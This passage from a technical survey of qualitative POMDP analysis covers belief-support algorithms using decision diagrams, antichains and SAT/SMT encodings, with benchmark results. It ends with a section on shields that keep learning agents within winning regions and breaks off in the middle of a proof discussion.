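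A small safety problem illustrates all three. A robot stands on a shelf with ten cells, numbered 1 to 10. At each step it must move either two cells right or three cells left, and it falls if it moves past either end. It learns nothing about its position unless it falls. The robot can ensure that it stays on the shelf forever exactly when its possible positions fit into a window of six consecutive cells. From the window 1–6, for example, it can move right twice, then left, right and left, which returns the window to 1–6. Of the 1,023 supports that contain only cells, 191 fit into such a window.

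### Exploring from the start

The first method computes the successors of the starting support for every action and observation. It repeats this for each new support until no more appear, then runs the fixpoint algorithm on the supports found. The answer for the starting support is correct because no strategy can reach any other support. If the robot knows its starting cell, it always knows its cell, so the search finds only 11 supports: the ten single cells and the fallen state.

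The method fails when many supports are reachable. In the example of the hidden loops with prime lengths, ten loops with 129 states in total lead to more than six billion supports.

A search can also stop as soon as it has found a winning strategy. *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri, 2001) describes such a search in the planning program MBP. To solve a support, the search must find one action after which it can solve every support that an observation can produce. It stores the largest supports it has solved and counts any subset of one of them as solved.

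The order of the search can greatly affect how long it takes. Bertoli and colleagues compared a depth-first search with one that prefers supports occurring at many unexplored points of the search. On the Ring benchmark at size 12, the depth-first search took 1,119 seconds and the other took 0.3 seconds. On the largest maze, the depth-first search took 5 seconds and the other took 190. Depth-first search does badly if it makes an early mistake. In a room with an area that the robot cannot leave, it had to explore that whole area before trying anything else, and it ran out of time on some instances.

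### Sets of supports as decision diagrams

The second method gives each state q a Boolean variable x_q, which is 1 if q belongs to the support and 0 otherwise. The window 1–6 becomes the row of bits 1111110000. A set of supports is then a Boolean function that is true for exactly the rows in the set.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents such a function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order. The diagram stores identical parts only once and skips variables that make no difference.

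The diagram for the shelf's winning region needs eight nodes. It first tests x₁ to x₄ in turn. If all four are 0, the possible cells lie between 5 and 10, and the answer is true. If x₁ is 1, the diagram jumps to x₇ and checks that x₇ to x₁₀ are all 0. If the first variable with value 1 is x₂, x₃ or x₄, the check starts at x₈, x₉ or x₁₀, respectively. On a shelf with 30 cells, eight nodes are still enough, although there are about 201 million winning supports.

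The diagram also accepts the row of zeros, which is not a support. An observation that cannot follow an action produces this row, so accepting it keeps the observation from counting against the action.

The update after action a and observation o sets each new bit separately:

x′_r = ⋁ x_q, over all states q with T(o, r | q, a) > 0

The symbol ⋁ means "or", so the new bit for r is 1 if at least one possible predecessor was in the old support. If the robot moves right and does not fall, then x′₃ = x₁, x′₄ = x₂ and so on. In version A of the door example, if listening reveals "left", then x′_L = x_L and x′_R = 0. If listening reveals nothing, both bits stay the same.

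Writing U(x, a, o) for the updated row, one round of the safety algorithm becomes

Wᵢ₊₁(x) = Wᵢ(x) ∧ ⋁ₐ ⋀ₒ Wᵢ(U(x, a, o)),

where ∧ and ⋀ mean "and". A BDD program evaluates this formula for all supports at once. The cost depends on the sizes of the diagrams and not directly on the number of supports.

Junges and colleagues generate an encoding like this for Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models. They split each update into two steps. The first records the action and the new observation, and the second sets all the bits, each by its own rule. The exact probabilities of the support MDP do not matter, so they use one placeholder value p, which limits the end values in the transition diagram to 0, p and 1. On a grid with obstacles and 37 states, the computation took six seconds. On a larger grid with 65 states, it exceeded the 6 GB memory limit.

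The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose an agent wakes up in one of 20 rooms, each with a hazard behind either its left or its right door. This gives 40 states, which the agent can't tell apart at first. After one step it sees the room number, and it must then open a door. A support is winning if it contains at most one of the two states for each room, and about 3.5 billion supports meet this condition.

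The diagram needs 40 nodes if it tests the two variables of each room one after the other, but 2,097,150 if it tests the "left" variables of all the rooms first, because it then has to record every combination of their values until it reaches the "right" variables. For some functions, every order gives a large diagram.

### Keeping only the largest winning supports

The third method relies on the fact that every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, so the maximal winning supports determine all the others. These maximal supports form an antichain, a collection of sets in which none contains another. Chatterjee and colleagues show in their 2007 paper on games how to run the fixpoint computation on antichains without building the full list of supports.

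A support S passes a round if, for some action a and every possible observation o, the successor U(S, a, o) is a subset of some set in the current antichain. On the shelf there is only one observation as long as the robot does not fall, so the rounds are easy to work out by hand:

| Round | Maximal supports |
|---|---|
| Start | 1–10 |
| 1 | 1–8, 4–10 |
| 2 | 1–6, 2–8, 4–10 |
| 3 | 1–6, 2–8, 4–9, 5–10 |
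| 4 | 1–6, 2–7, 3–8, 4–9, 5–10 |
| 5 | no change |

In round 1, moving right is safe from cells 1–8 and moving left is safe from cells 4–10. In round 2, a move must also end inside one of these two sets. Moving right ends inside 1–8 if the robot starts in 1–6, and inside 4–10 if it starts in 2–8. Moving left ends inside 1–8 if the robot starts in 4–10, and inside 4–10 only if it starts in 7–10. The set 7–10 adds nothing because 4–10 contains it.

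The five final sets represent all 191 winning supports. Five sets are also enough for 30 cells, with 26 neighboring cells in each set. The robot moves right from the first three windows in the last row of changes and left from the other two. For a smaller support, it uses the action of any window that contains that support.

Antichains can become large. In the example with 20 rooms, each maximal winning support contains one side for each room, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) maximal winning supports. The BDD with the good order represents the same winning region with 40 nodes.

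A single round can also be slow. The obvious way to find the maximal supports for one action is to assign a set from the antichain to each observation, then collect the states whose successors all lie in the assigned sets. With t sets and p observations, there are up to tᵖ assignments. In *Alpaga*, Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) note that no polynomial algorithm is known for this step and that a closely related decision problem is NP-hard.

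Their program, Alpaga, therefore combines antichains with BDDs. While it computes a round, it uses one variable per state, so a single diagram represents all the candidate supports. It stores the resulting maximal supports separately, each as a set of state numbers written in binary. For 1,000 states, this encoding takes 10 variables instead of 1,000.

Alpaga solves games against an opponent and looks for strategies that win on every run. For safety, this approach is also correct for POMDPs, as Chatterjee and colleagues note in their 2009 paper. For reachability, it can be too strict: such a solver reports a loss in version A of the door example, which the agent wins almost surely but not surely.

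The subset property also holds for almost-sure reachability, because a winning strategy has to succeed from every state in the support. Positive winning only requires a positive probability of success from one state in the support, so the property is reversed, and adding states to a winning support leaves it winning. A program then only needs to store the winning single states.

*Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) applies the technique to games in which a player does not know how many opponents there are.

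### Temporal-logic tasks for robots

For parity objectives with finite memory, the belief support is not enough, so the algorithm uses labels that also record which states are settled. The general bound for a coBüchi objective on |S| states is 2^(6·|S|) labels, far too many to implement directly. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) made the algorithm practical for a range of robot problems with two changes.

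The first change stores information only about states in the current support, since the process cannot be in any other state. The second uses the simpler labels described earlier for coBüchi objectives, which leave out the priority sets of the reachable recurrent classes.

For a model with 100 states, the general bound is 2⁶⁰⁰ labels. If the agent never considers more than five states possible, each support needs at most 2⁵ = 32 labels, one for each choice of settled states. The running time is therefore exponential in the size of the largest reachable support rather than in the total number of states.

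One benchmark is a space shuttle that delivers supplies to two stations and docks by backing into them. It must keep delivering to both forever and bump into a station only finitely often. When the largest priority counts, bumping has priority 3, a delivery to the station visited less recently has priority 2, and everything else has priority 1. In the hallway and maze problems, the robot has to do one of the following:

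- reach one marked area;
- visit several areas in a fixed order while avoiding another;
- visit several areas in any order;
- visit two areas infinitely often;
- visit two areas infinitely often and two others only finitely often.

Each task needs some memory of what the robot has done, which the model stores in extra states. In the smaller hallway, the model has 120 states when the task is to reach one area and 453 when it is to visit three areas in any order.

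| Benchmark | States | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 11–15 | 0.07–1.0 |
| Cheese maze | 11–23 | 0.03–6.6 |
| Grid | 33–129 | 0.7–5.9 |
| RockSample | 1,025–3,921 | 0.5–15 |
| Hallway | 120–453 | 0.7–5.0 |
| Hallway 2 | 184–709 | 1.2–20 |
| Mazes A and B | 154–641 | 16–668 |
| Maze C | 110–439 | 0.8–1.6 |

These results date from 2014 and appeared at a robotics conference in 2015. The program was written in Java and ran on a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. Without the two changes, it did not work on any of the examples.

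Some small models took longer to solve than much larger ones. In RockSample, a rover knows its own position and those of all the rocks, but not which rocks are useful. The program solved the version with 3,921 states in 15 seconds. In Maze B, the robot starts at a random location and gets no feedback outside the marked areas. The hardest Maze B task has only 258 states but took 668 seconds. In the shuttle problem, lengthening the route from 11 to 15 states made the shuttle more uncertain about its position and increased the running time 14-fold. Chatterjee and colleagues expect the method to be inefficient whenever supports are large.

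### The same problem in AI planning

Planning researchers arrived at nearly the same problem without probabilities, by asking only which outcomes of an action are possible. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan, which correspond to three ways of winning a reachability objective:

| Plan | Requirement | Corresponding criterion |
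|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some run reaches the goal | Positive winning |
| Strong | Every run reaches the goal | Sure winning |
| Strong cyclic | The goal always remains reachable | Almost-sure winning |

The last correspondence holds for plans with finite memory. In version A of the door example, listening until the side is known is a strong cyclic plan but not a strong one.

The 2001 search in MBP looks only for strong plans, which contain no loops. In *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (2006), Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues tested several search orders for finding such plans. The best combined estimates of the distance to the goal with a preference for reducing uncertainty.

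*Strong Cyclic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore, 2006) studies plans with loops. It distinguishes versions of the problem by how long the agent may take to notice that it has reached the goal. In the earlier example, s eventually moves to a target t that looks the same as s. The agent reaches t with probability 1 but never finds out, so it wins only if it does not have to know that it has reached t.

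Planning researchers took decision diagrams and fixpoint algorithms from model checking, the automated verification of system models. Model-checking researchers also took ideas from planning. Junges and colleagues say their decision-diagram method can be seen as a reimplementation of an earlier approach to strong cyclic planning by Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore.

In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen studies goals that the agent must reach infinitely often, which correspond to Büchi objectives. With partial observation, deciding whether a plan exists takes doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for almost-sure Büchi objectives in POMDPs. As in Reif's hardest games, the extra exponential comes from the compact input, in which n state variables can describe 2ⁿ states.

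Rintanen also shows that a plan may need memory beyond the support. His example has three states, a, b and c, and the agent receives no information. One action swaps b and c, the other swaps a and b, and the goal is to visit b infinitely often. If all three states are possible at the start, they remain possible forever. Repeating the first action fails from a, and repeating the second fails from c, but alternating them works from every state.

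Rintanen's algorithm therefore stores how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal from each possible state. An agent that can randomize does not need this information. If it picks one of the two actions at random at every step, it visits b infinitely often with probability 1. This is consistent with the result that randomized belief-based strategies suffice for almost-sure Büchi objectives.

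## Finding winning strategies with a SAT solver

A program can also search for a winning strategy directly, without listing belief supports. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, note that a little memory is enough in many practical cases, although some POMDPs need exponential memory. If the number of memory states is small and fixed in advance, almost-sure reachability is NP-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete, so it is well suited to SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas.

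### Why small strategies are easier to find

A memoryless strategy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Whether it wins almost surely (with probability 1) depends only on which actions it plays with positive probability, so a candidate is a set of allowed actions for each observation. To check a candidate, a program follows the allowed actions from every possible starting state and checks that they never lead to a bad state and that every state they reach has a path to a target through allowed actions. This takes polynomial time, so deciding whether a winning memoryless strategy exists is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly.

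The hard part is finding the right candidate. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion.

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, setting x to true and y to false satisfies "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". Every problem in NP translates into SAT. A SAT solver picks a value for a variable, derives what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the cause of each contradiction as a new constraint, which prevents the same contradiction from recurring. The worst case still takes exponential time, but solvers often finish quickly on formulas from practical problems.

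A translation in the other direction shows that finding a memoryless strategy is as hard as SAT. It turns a formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z" into a POMDP that starts by picking a random clause, hidden from the agent. The agent then sees the names of the clause's variables one at a time and answers "true" or "false" to each. It reaches the target as soon as an answer makes the clause true, and it reaches Bad if no answer does. A memoryless agent gives x the same answer in every clause, so it wins almost surely if and only if its answers satisfy the formula. Randomizing an answer does not help, because every clause still needs one answer that always makes it true.

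A fixed memory size also makes limit-sure reachability decidable, although it is undecidable for finite-memory strategies in general. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that the limit-sure question has the same complexity as the almost-sure question, though their answers can differ. Suppose a blind agent starts in a state Early, which turns into Ready with probability 1/2 whenever the agent waits. The agent wins if it acts in Ready and loses if it acts in Early. A memoryless agent that acts with probability δ at each step loses with probability 2δ/(1 + δ), or about 2% for δ = 0.01. Lowering δ brings this risk arbitrarily close to 0, but at δ = 0 the agent never acts, so it cannot win with probability 1.

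### The formula

Junges and colleagues use a slightly adapted version of the original encoding. It assumes that observations belong to states, and writes o(q) for the observation of state q. There are three groups of variables:

- A(o, a) is true if the strategy plays action a with positive probability at observation o.
- C(q) is true if the strategy can reach state q.
- P(q, j) is true if a path of at most j steps leads from q to a target under the allowed actions.

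The number k is the longest path that the formula considers. Targets have a path of length 0, and no other state does. The remaining constraints are as follows, where q′ stands for a state that action a can reach from q:

| Constraint | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C(q) | every starting state q | The process can start here. |
| ⋁ₐ A(o, a) | every observation o | The agent always has an allowed action. |
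| ¬C(q) | every bad state q | The agent never reaches a bad state. |
| C(q) ∧ A(o(q), a) → C(q′) | all q, a and q′ | Every possible successor of a reached state is also reached. |
| C(q) → P(q, k) | every q that is not a target | Every reached state has a path to a target. |
| P(q, j) ↔ ⋁ₐ [A(o(q), a) ∧ ⋁ P(q′, j − 1)] | every q that is neither a target nor bad, j from 1 to k | A path consists of one allowed step and a shorter path. |

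The formula lets the solver mark a state as reached when it is not. This is harmless because it only adds states that must satisfy the other constraints.

Suppose the solver finds a solution, and the agent picks uniformly among the allowed actions. The rank of a state q is the smallest j for which P(q, j) is true. From a reached state of rank 5, some allowed action can lead to a state of rank 4 or less, from there another can lead to rank 3 or less, and so on down to a target. By the earlier argument for pairs of state and support, the agent reaches a target almost surely.

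A memoryless strategy does not depend on the support, so ranking the states is enough. In the earlier example with s₁ and s₂, the formula correctly has no solution, because s₂ has no path to the target.

With observations attached to states, version A of the door example has six states: Exit, Bad, L and R for when the agent has just heard nothing, and copies of L and R for when it has just heard the hazard's side. The solver can allow listening after silence, opening the right door after "left" and opening the left door after "right". The two copies then have rank 1, and L and R have rank 2, so k = 2 is enough. In version B, both sides remain possible after every hint. Allowing the agent to open a door would make C(Bad) true, and listening alone never leads to Exit, so no value of k gives a solution.

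### Adding memory by copying the model

To search for strategies with m memory states, one makes m copies of the POMDP. The agent sees which copy it is in, and each action also selects the next copy. A memoryless strategy for the enlarged model is then a strategy with m memory states for the original, because the copy number serves as the memory.

This works well for small m. If the agent needs two memory states, a model with 500 states grows to 1,000. For the five hidden loops with prime lengths, the agent needs 2,310 memory states, so the 28 loop states become 64,680.

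If the formula has no solution for m memory states, a strategy with more memory may still win. A program therefore tries m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can rule out a winning strategy only after reaching the exponential memory bound, so in practice the method finds winning strategies much more easily than it shows that none exist.

Allowing several actions at one observation can save memory. In the earlier example, where a locked door and a sticking door look alike, the solver allows pulling either door, so the agent needs no memory. Pandey and Rintanen (2018), in *Planning for Partial Observability by SAT and Graph Constraints*, allow only one action for each memory state and observation, so their encoding needs two memory states here to let the agent alternate between the doors.

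### Ranks without a fixed path length

If k is at least the number of states, the formula has a solution exactly when a memoryless winning strategy exists, since a shortest path never visits a state twice. But a model with 1,000 states then needs a million P variables. A smaller k gives a smaller formula, and every solution is still a winning strategy, but the solver may miss strategies whose paths are longer than k.

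Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies chose small values of k by hand. They used k = 2 for the solvable instances of their Escape benchmark, in which a robot must evade another. Pandey and Rintanen object that the longest paths without repeated states have dozens of steps and that the small bound lacks a justification. This objection matters only for negative answers, because a strategy found with k = 2 meets a stricter condition than necessary and therefore wins.

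Pandey and Rintanen remove k. Their encoding requires an arrow from each reached non-target state to one possible next state, and the arrows may not form a cycle. Since there are finitely many states, following the arrows must eventually lead to a target. The formula grows linearly with the size of the graph instead of quadratically, and the solver, GraphSAT, has a built-in check for cycles.

In one comb-shaped maze, where the robot needs three memory states, the newer encoding cut the running time from 1,573 seconds to 0.81. Across the 2018 tests it was often 100 to 1,000 times faster, and the largest formulas shrank by a factor of about 1,000. For one chain of rooms, however, only the older encoding let the solver show within an hour that two memory states were too few.

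All these tests used almost-sure Büchi objectives, which need only a small change. The process continues after it visits a target, and every state that the strategy can then reach must again have a path to a target.

Junges and colleagues achieve the same effect with numbers. They give each state q a real-valued rank R(q) and replace the constraints on P with

C(q) → ⋁ₐ [A(o(q), a) ∧ ⋁ (R(q) > R(q′))]

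for every q that is neither a target nor bad. Every reached state thus has a possible successor with a lower rank. A path of falling ranks cannot return to a state it has already visited, so it must end at a target. The path can have any length, but the formula contains only one number per state. Solving it requires an SMT solver, which combines a SAT solver with reasoning about other kinds of constraint, in this case comparisons between numbers.

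### Handing over to an earlier strategy

Copying the model has two further limitations. Someone must choose the amount of memory in advance, and the result is a single strategy for one starting support. Junges and colleagues instead build a winning region out of many simple strategies. The basic version of their method repeats three steps:

1. Ask the solver for a memoryless strategy that wins from at least one support not yet covered.
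2. For each observation, store the set of reached states that have this observation.
3. Add a new action, called a shortcut, which stands for following this strategy from now on. It leads to a target from the states where the strategy wins, and to a bad state from all others.

Each stored set is a winning support, because the same strategy wins from every state in it, and it also covers its nonempty subsets.

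A shortcut never turns a losing support into a winning one. If the support contains a state outside the stored set, taking the shortcut might lead to a bad state. In the door example without listening, one strategy wins from {L} and another from {R}. Each provides a shortcut, but neither is safe from {L, R}.

Later strategies can use shortcuts like any other action. A strategy that is memoryless in the SAT encoding may then have two phases, and the agent has to remember which phase it is in. The next strategy can switch to this one, so the available memory grows with each round.

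Rebuilding the model in every round takes time, so the faster version leaves the POMDP unchanged and adds the stored sets to the formula. At each observation, the solver picks one stored set that the strategy may hand over to, and a constraint rules out the choice if the agent could be in a state outside that set. The strategy can also take one more action before handing over, even if the observation stays the same.

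In the example with five hidden loops, the method can work backward from the moment when finishing is safe. It first stores the support in which every loop is at its last state. It then repeatedly finds the support from which one tick leads to the support it last stored. It needs at least 2,310 rounds, because it stores only one support per observation in each round, but it never has to copy the 28 loop states.

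Two additions reduce the number of solver calls. After finding a strategy, the program keeps the strategy's choices fixed and checks whether it also wins from other states. Between rounds, the program uses fast graph searches to find observations for which a single action leads from every state with that observation into the region already known to be winning.

### The cheese maze

Junges and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze of 11 cells:

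| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |

The agent has to reach cell 10 without entering cell 9 or 11. It sees only which directions have neighboring cells, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike, as do cells 2 and 4.

Suppose the agent knows that it is in cell 6 or 8. It must go north, because going south leads to a bad cell, 9 or 11. To reach cell 10, it must later go south from cell 7, where it gets the same observation as in cells 6 and 8. A memoryless strategy that allows only north at this observation never reaches cell 10, and one that also allows south may enter a bad cell. The support {6, 8} therefore has no memoryless winning strategy.

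There is a winning strategy from cells 1 and 5. The agent goes east from 1, west from 5, and south from 3 and 7. In cells 2 and 4, it goes east or west at random. It may move back and forth for a while, but it reaches cell 3 with probability 1 and then goes south twice. Going south at the observation that cells 6, 7 and 8 share is safe because the agent never visits 6 or 8.

The first round stores this strategy. In the second round, the solver allows north at {6, 8}, which leads to cell 1 or 5, where the strategy takes the shortcut. The combined strategy needs only two memory states, one for each phase. From cell 6 it takes seven steps on average, compared with five on the shortest route.

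The support {6, 7, 8} is winning as well. Going north from 7 leads to cell 3, where the first strategy also wins, so the agent can start without knowing which of the three columns it is in.

### Regions that the method can miss

Unlike the fixpoint algorithms, the iterative method starts from the targets and adds supports until no strategy of the permitted form can add more. Every region it finds is winning, even if it is stopped after a few rounds. It always terminates because there are finitely many supports, but the final region may not be the largest winning region.

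A variation on an earlier example shows how it can get stuck. In the original, states p and q look alike and alternate, action a is safe only in p, and action b is safe only in q. In the variation, each safe step also has a 10% chance of leading to a visible target. An agent that knows it starts in p can reach the target almost surely by alternating between a and b.

No memoryless strategy wins from {p}, because one of the two actions would be wrong every second step. Handing over does not help either, because the method would need a stored strategy for {q} to cover {p}, and vice versa, so it finds neither. If one copies the model to add a second memory state, the solver finds the alternating strategy at once. With enough copies, the method finds the largest region in every POMDP, but the number of copies may be exponential.

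A partial region can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of winning that is valid for any collection of winning supports. Missing supports can only make the bound lower.

### Measured running times

Junges and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of the earlier encoding and with decision diagrams for the belief-support MDP. They used six kinds of grid problem:

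- **Rocks:** find out which of two rocks are valuable, and bring a valuable one to a drop-off zone without collecting a dangerous one.
- **Refuel:** cross the grid on a limited battery, with noisy information about position and charge.
- **Evade:** reach a destination without being caught by a faster agent.
- **Avoid:** keep away from patrols that move at uncertain speeds.
- **Intercept:** meet another agent before it leaves through one of two exits.
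- **Obstacle:** reach the exit past hidden traps, with an uncertain start and uncertain movement.

The figures, published in 2021, come from runs on one core of a laptop, limited to 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Times are in seconds. "First win" is the time the iterative method took to find a strategy for the starting support, and "full run" is the time until it found no more supports. The single-formula columns show the earlier encoding, first with the best values of m and k for each instance and then with m = 2 and k = 30 for every instance.

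| Instance | States | Supports | First win | Full run | Single formula, best m and k | Single formula, fixed m and k | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 4 × 4 | 331 | 3.5 · 10⁵ | 17 | 19 | 120 | timeout | 400 |
| Rocks 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 · 10²⁵ | 226 | 753 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Refuel 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 · 10¹⁴ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
| Refuel 7 × 7 | 302 | 7.4 · 10¹⁹ | 2 | 3 | < 1 | 37 | out of memory |
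| Evade 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 1.1 · 10⁸ | 49 | 142 | 12 | timeout | timeout |
| Evade 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 · 10¹¹ | 576 | 613 | 270 | timeout | timeout |
| Avoid 6 × 6 | 5,976 | 1.1 · 10¹⁵ | 10 | 167 | 22 | timeout | timeout |
| Avoid 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 40 | 745 | 53 | timeout | timeout |
| Intercept 7 × 7, view 1 | 4,705 | 6.4 · 10¹⁰ | 11 | 116 | 8 | 28 | timeout |
| Intercept 7 × 7, view 2 | 4,705 | 2.7 · 10⁹ | 2 | 86 | 1 | 18 | timeout |
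| Obstacle 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 · 10⁹ | < 1 | 2 | 1 | no strategy | 6 |
| Obstacle 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | < 1 | 30 | 195 | no strategy | out of memory |

The iterative method was the only one to finish on all twelve instances. With the best settings, the single formula was faster on five of them, including both Evade grids, but these times exclude the trial and error needed to find the settings. With fixed settings, the single formula solved only four instances. On Evade 6 × 6, it took 12 seconds with one memory state and k = 20, but timed out with two memory states and k = 30. On Obstacle 8 × 8, it needed five memory states and k = 50.

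The support counts make some problems look harder than they are, because they include every set of states that share an observation, even sets that cannot occur. In Obstacle 6 × 6, the count is about 2³⁰, since 30 of the 37 states share an observation. The iterative method's running time depends more on how many rounds and solver calls it needs. Rocks 6 × 6 took 284 rounds and 13,650 calls, while Avoid 7 × 7, with 16 times as many states, took 4 rounds and 1,027 calls.

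A full run takes longer than finding one strategy but covers far more supports. In Obstacle 8 × 8, the region grew from 4.5 billion supports to 380 trillion. The additional supports give an agent more choices if it uses the region at run time.

### Newer solvers

The encodings above all list the states one by one. *Planning with Partial Observability by SAT*, by Fadnis and Rintanen, instead describes states by Boolean properties, such as whether the robot is in column 3. The solver builds a graph of possible runs in which one node can stand for many states, because the node fixes only the properties that matter at that point.

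The formula only requires the agent to take the same action at any two nodes it cannot tell apart. It does not list an action for every combination of observations, of which there are 2ⁿ for n yes-or-no observations. On a logistics problem with 19 properties and 9 observations, this version found a plan in 13 minutes, while a version with an explicit table of actions ran out of its 8 GB of memory. The explicit table was faster on some small problems.

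The largest problems had tens of thousands of states, but the method handles only actions without random outcomes and plans without loops. It therefore looks for sure wins and could not solve version A of the door example. Fadnis and Rintanen say the method does not yet compete with the best planners for such problems.

Other work does use the exact probabilities. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) combines SAT-style search with a probabilistic model checker and can restrict the search to strategies in the form of decision trees.

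## From winning supports to a shield

A solver's winning region comes with a strategy that wins from every support in it. An agent that learns by trial and error, or plans for rewards, will rarely follow that strategy. A shield lets the agent choose freely among the actions that keep it inside the region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learning agents, and Junges and colleagues later defined them for reach-avoid objectives in POMDPs.

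### The allowed actions and the run-time loop

Let W be a winning region. At each support S in W, the shield allows the actions

ν(S) = {a : U(S, a, o) is in W for every observation o that can follow}

and blocks all others. The safety algorithm applies the same test in each of its rounds. In version A of the door example, the largest winning region for reaching Exit without visiting Bad contains four supports:

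| Support | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | listen | open left, open right |
| {L} | listen, open right | open left |
| {R} | listen, open left | open right |
| {Exit} | all | none |

At run time, a program keeps track of the current support S and repeats four steps:

1. Look up the allowed actions ν(S).
2. Let the agent choose one of them, call it a.
3. Carry out a and receive an observation o.
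4. Replace S with U(S, a, o).

Suppose the agent hears nothing on its first three listens. The support stays {L, R}, so the agent can only listen again. If the fourth listen reveals that the hazard is on the left, the support becomes {L}. The agent may now open the right door or keep listening, and it can base this choice on any criterion, such as rewards, its exact belief or the output of a neural network.

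*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) treats the support tracker and the shield as separate aids. An agent can use the current support as an extra input without a shield. This may help it learn but does not make it safe, because the support describes only where the agent might be now, not where its actions could lead.

A shield can enforce the table in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted choices, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and then replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*). With a post-shield, step 4 must use the replacement, because that is the action that changed the state.

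The program does not need an explicit table for a large region, because it can check each possible successor of S against the stored maximal winning supports.

### Any allowed choice is safe

For a safety objective, the agent can choose among the allowed actions in any way. Every allowed action keeps the support in W, and no support in W contains a bad state, so the agent stays safe even if it is untrained or tries to do harm.

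If W is a subset of W′, every action a that W allows at a support S is also allowed by W′, because all successors of S under a are in W and therefore in W′. The largest winning region therefore gives the largest set of allowed actions at every support.

With the largest region, the shield also never interferes with a strategy that is already safe. Every action it blocks leads, with positive probability, to a support outside the region, from which every strategy may fail. A strategy that is almost surely safe never takes such an action. Heck and colleagues state the corresponding result for fully observed MDPs, where a shield that allows no risk can guarantee safety and still permit every safe strategy.

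A smaller region may block harmless actions. In version A, suppose W contains {L, R}, {L} and {R} but not {Exit}. The shield then allows only listening, even when the agent knows which door is safe.

If W contains only {L, R}, the shield blocks every action, because even listening may lead to {L} or {R}. Junges and colleagues call a set of supports deadlock-free if each support in it has an action whose successor supports are all in the set. The largest winning region for safety is deadlock-free, since the fixpoint algorithm deletes every support without such an action. The union of two deadlock-free regions is also deadlock-free, so a program can compute several regions separately and merge them.

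### Staying inside does not guarantee progress

For a reach-avoid objective, the agent must also reach a target. The table for version A allows listening at every support, so an agent can listen forever. It then never visits Bad or leaves the winning region, but it also never reaches Exit.

The region must at least make progress possible. Junges and colleagues call a region productive if every support in it has a path of allowed actions to a support that contains only targets. In version A, the full region is deadlock-free and productive, but the region without {Exit} is only deadlock-free.

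Productivity means that the agent can reach a target, but it may never do so. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) states that an agent that stays within a productive winning region is guaranteed to meet the reach-avoid objective. The agent that listens forever is a counterexample, so the guarantee also needs a condition on how the agent behaves.

The definition of productivity also needs a correction for regions smaller than the largest one. Suppose s₁ and s₂ look alike, the agent starts in each with probability 1/2, and it has two actions:

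- Action a leads from s₁ to a visible target t with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. In s₂ it has no effect.
- Action b leads from s₂ to t, and from s₁ to a visible corridor that always leads to t.

The agent wins by playing b. Suppose the region contains {s₁, s₂}, {s₁}, {s₂} and {t} but not the corridor. The shield blocks b at {s₁, s₂}, because b might lead to the corridor. The region is still productive by the definition above, since a can lead from {s₁, s₂} to {t}. But if the agent starts in s₂, it can only play a, which does nothing there, so it never reaches t, and its overall probability of reaching t is at most 1/2.

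The remedy is to require that, for each support S in W and each state q in S, allowed actions provide a path from the pair (q, S) to a target, as in the pair algorithm for almost-sure reachability. The largest winning region meets this condition. So do the regions from the SAT-based search, because each set the search stores comes with a strategy that wins from every state in the set and never leaves the region.

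### Fair agents reach the target

Junges and colleagues call a strategy fair if, at every support that occurs infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A strategy that listens forever at {L} is not fair, because it never opens the right door. They prove that every fair strategy that obeys the shield meets the reach-avoid objective with probability 1 from every support in the region.

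Their proof fixes the strategy, which makes the process a Markov chain. If the chain is finite, it eventually enters a recurrent class. From every situation in this class, allowed actions can lead to a target. Since the agent keeps taking every allowed action, the class must contain a target, and the probability of avoiding targets forever is 0.

This argument has a gap if the agent has memory, because the agent may take every action infinitely often but always at the wrong moments. Suppose the hidden state is x₀ or x₁, each with probability 1/2. Action a moves x₀ to x₁, and moves x₁ either to a visible target or to x₀, with probability 1/2 each. Action b swaps x₀ and x₁. Both actions are safe, and always playing a reaches the target almost surely.

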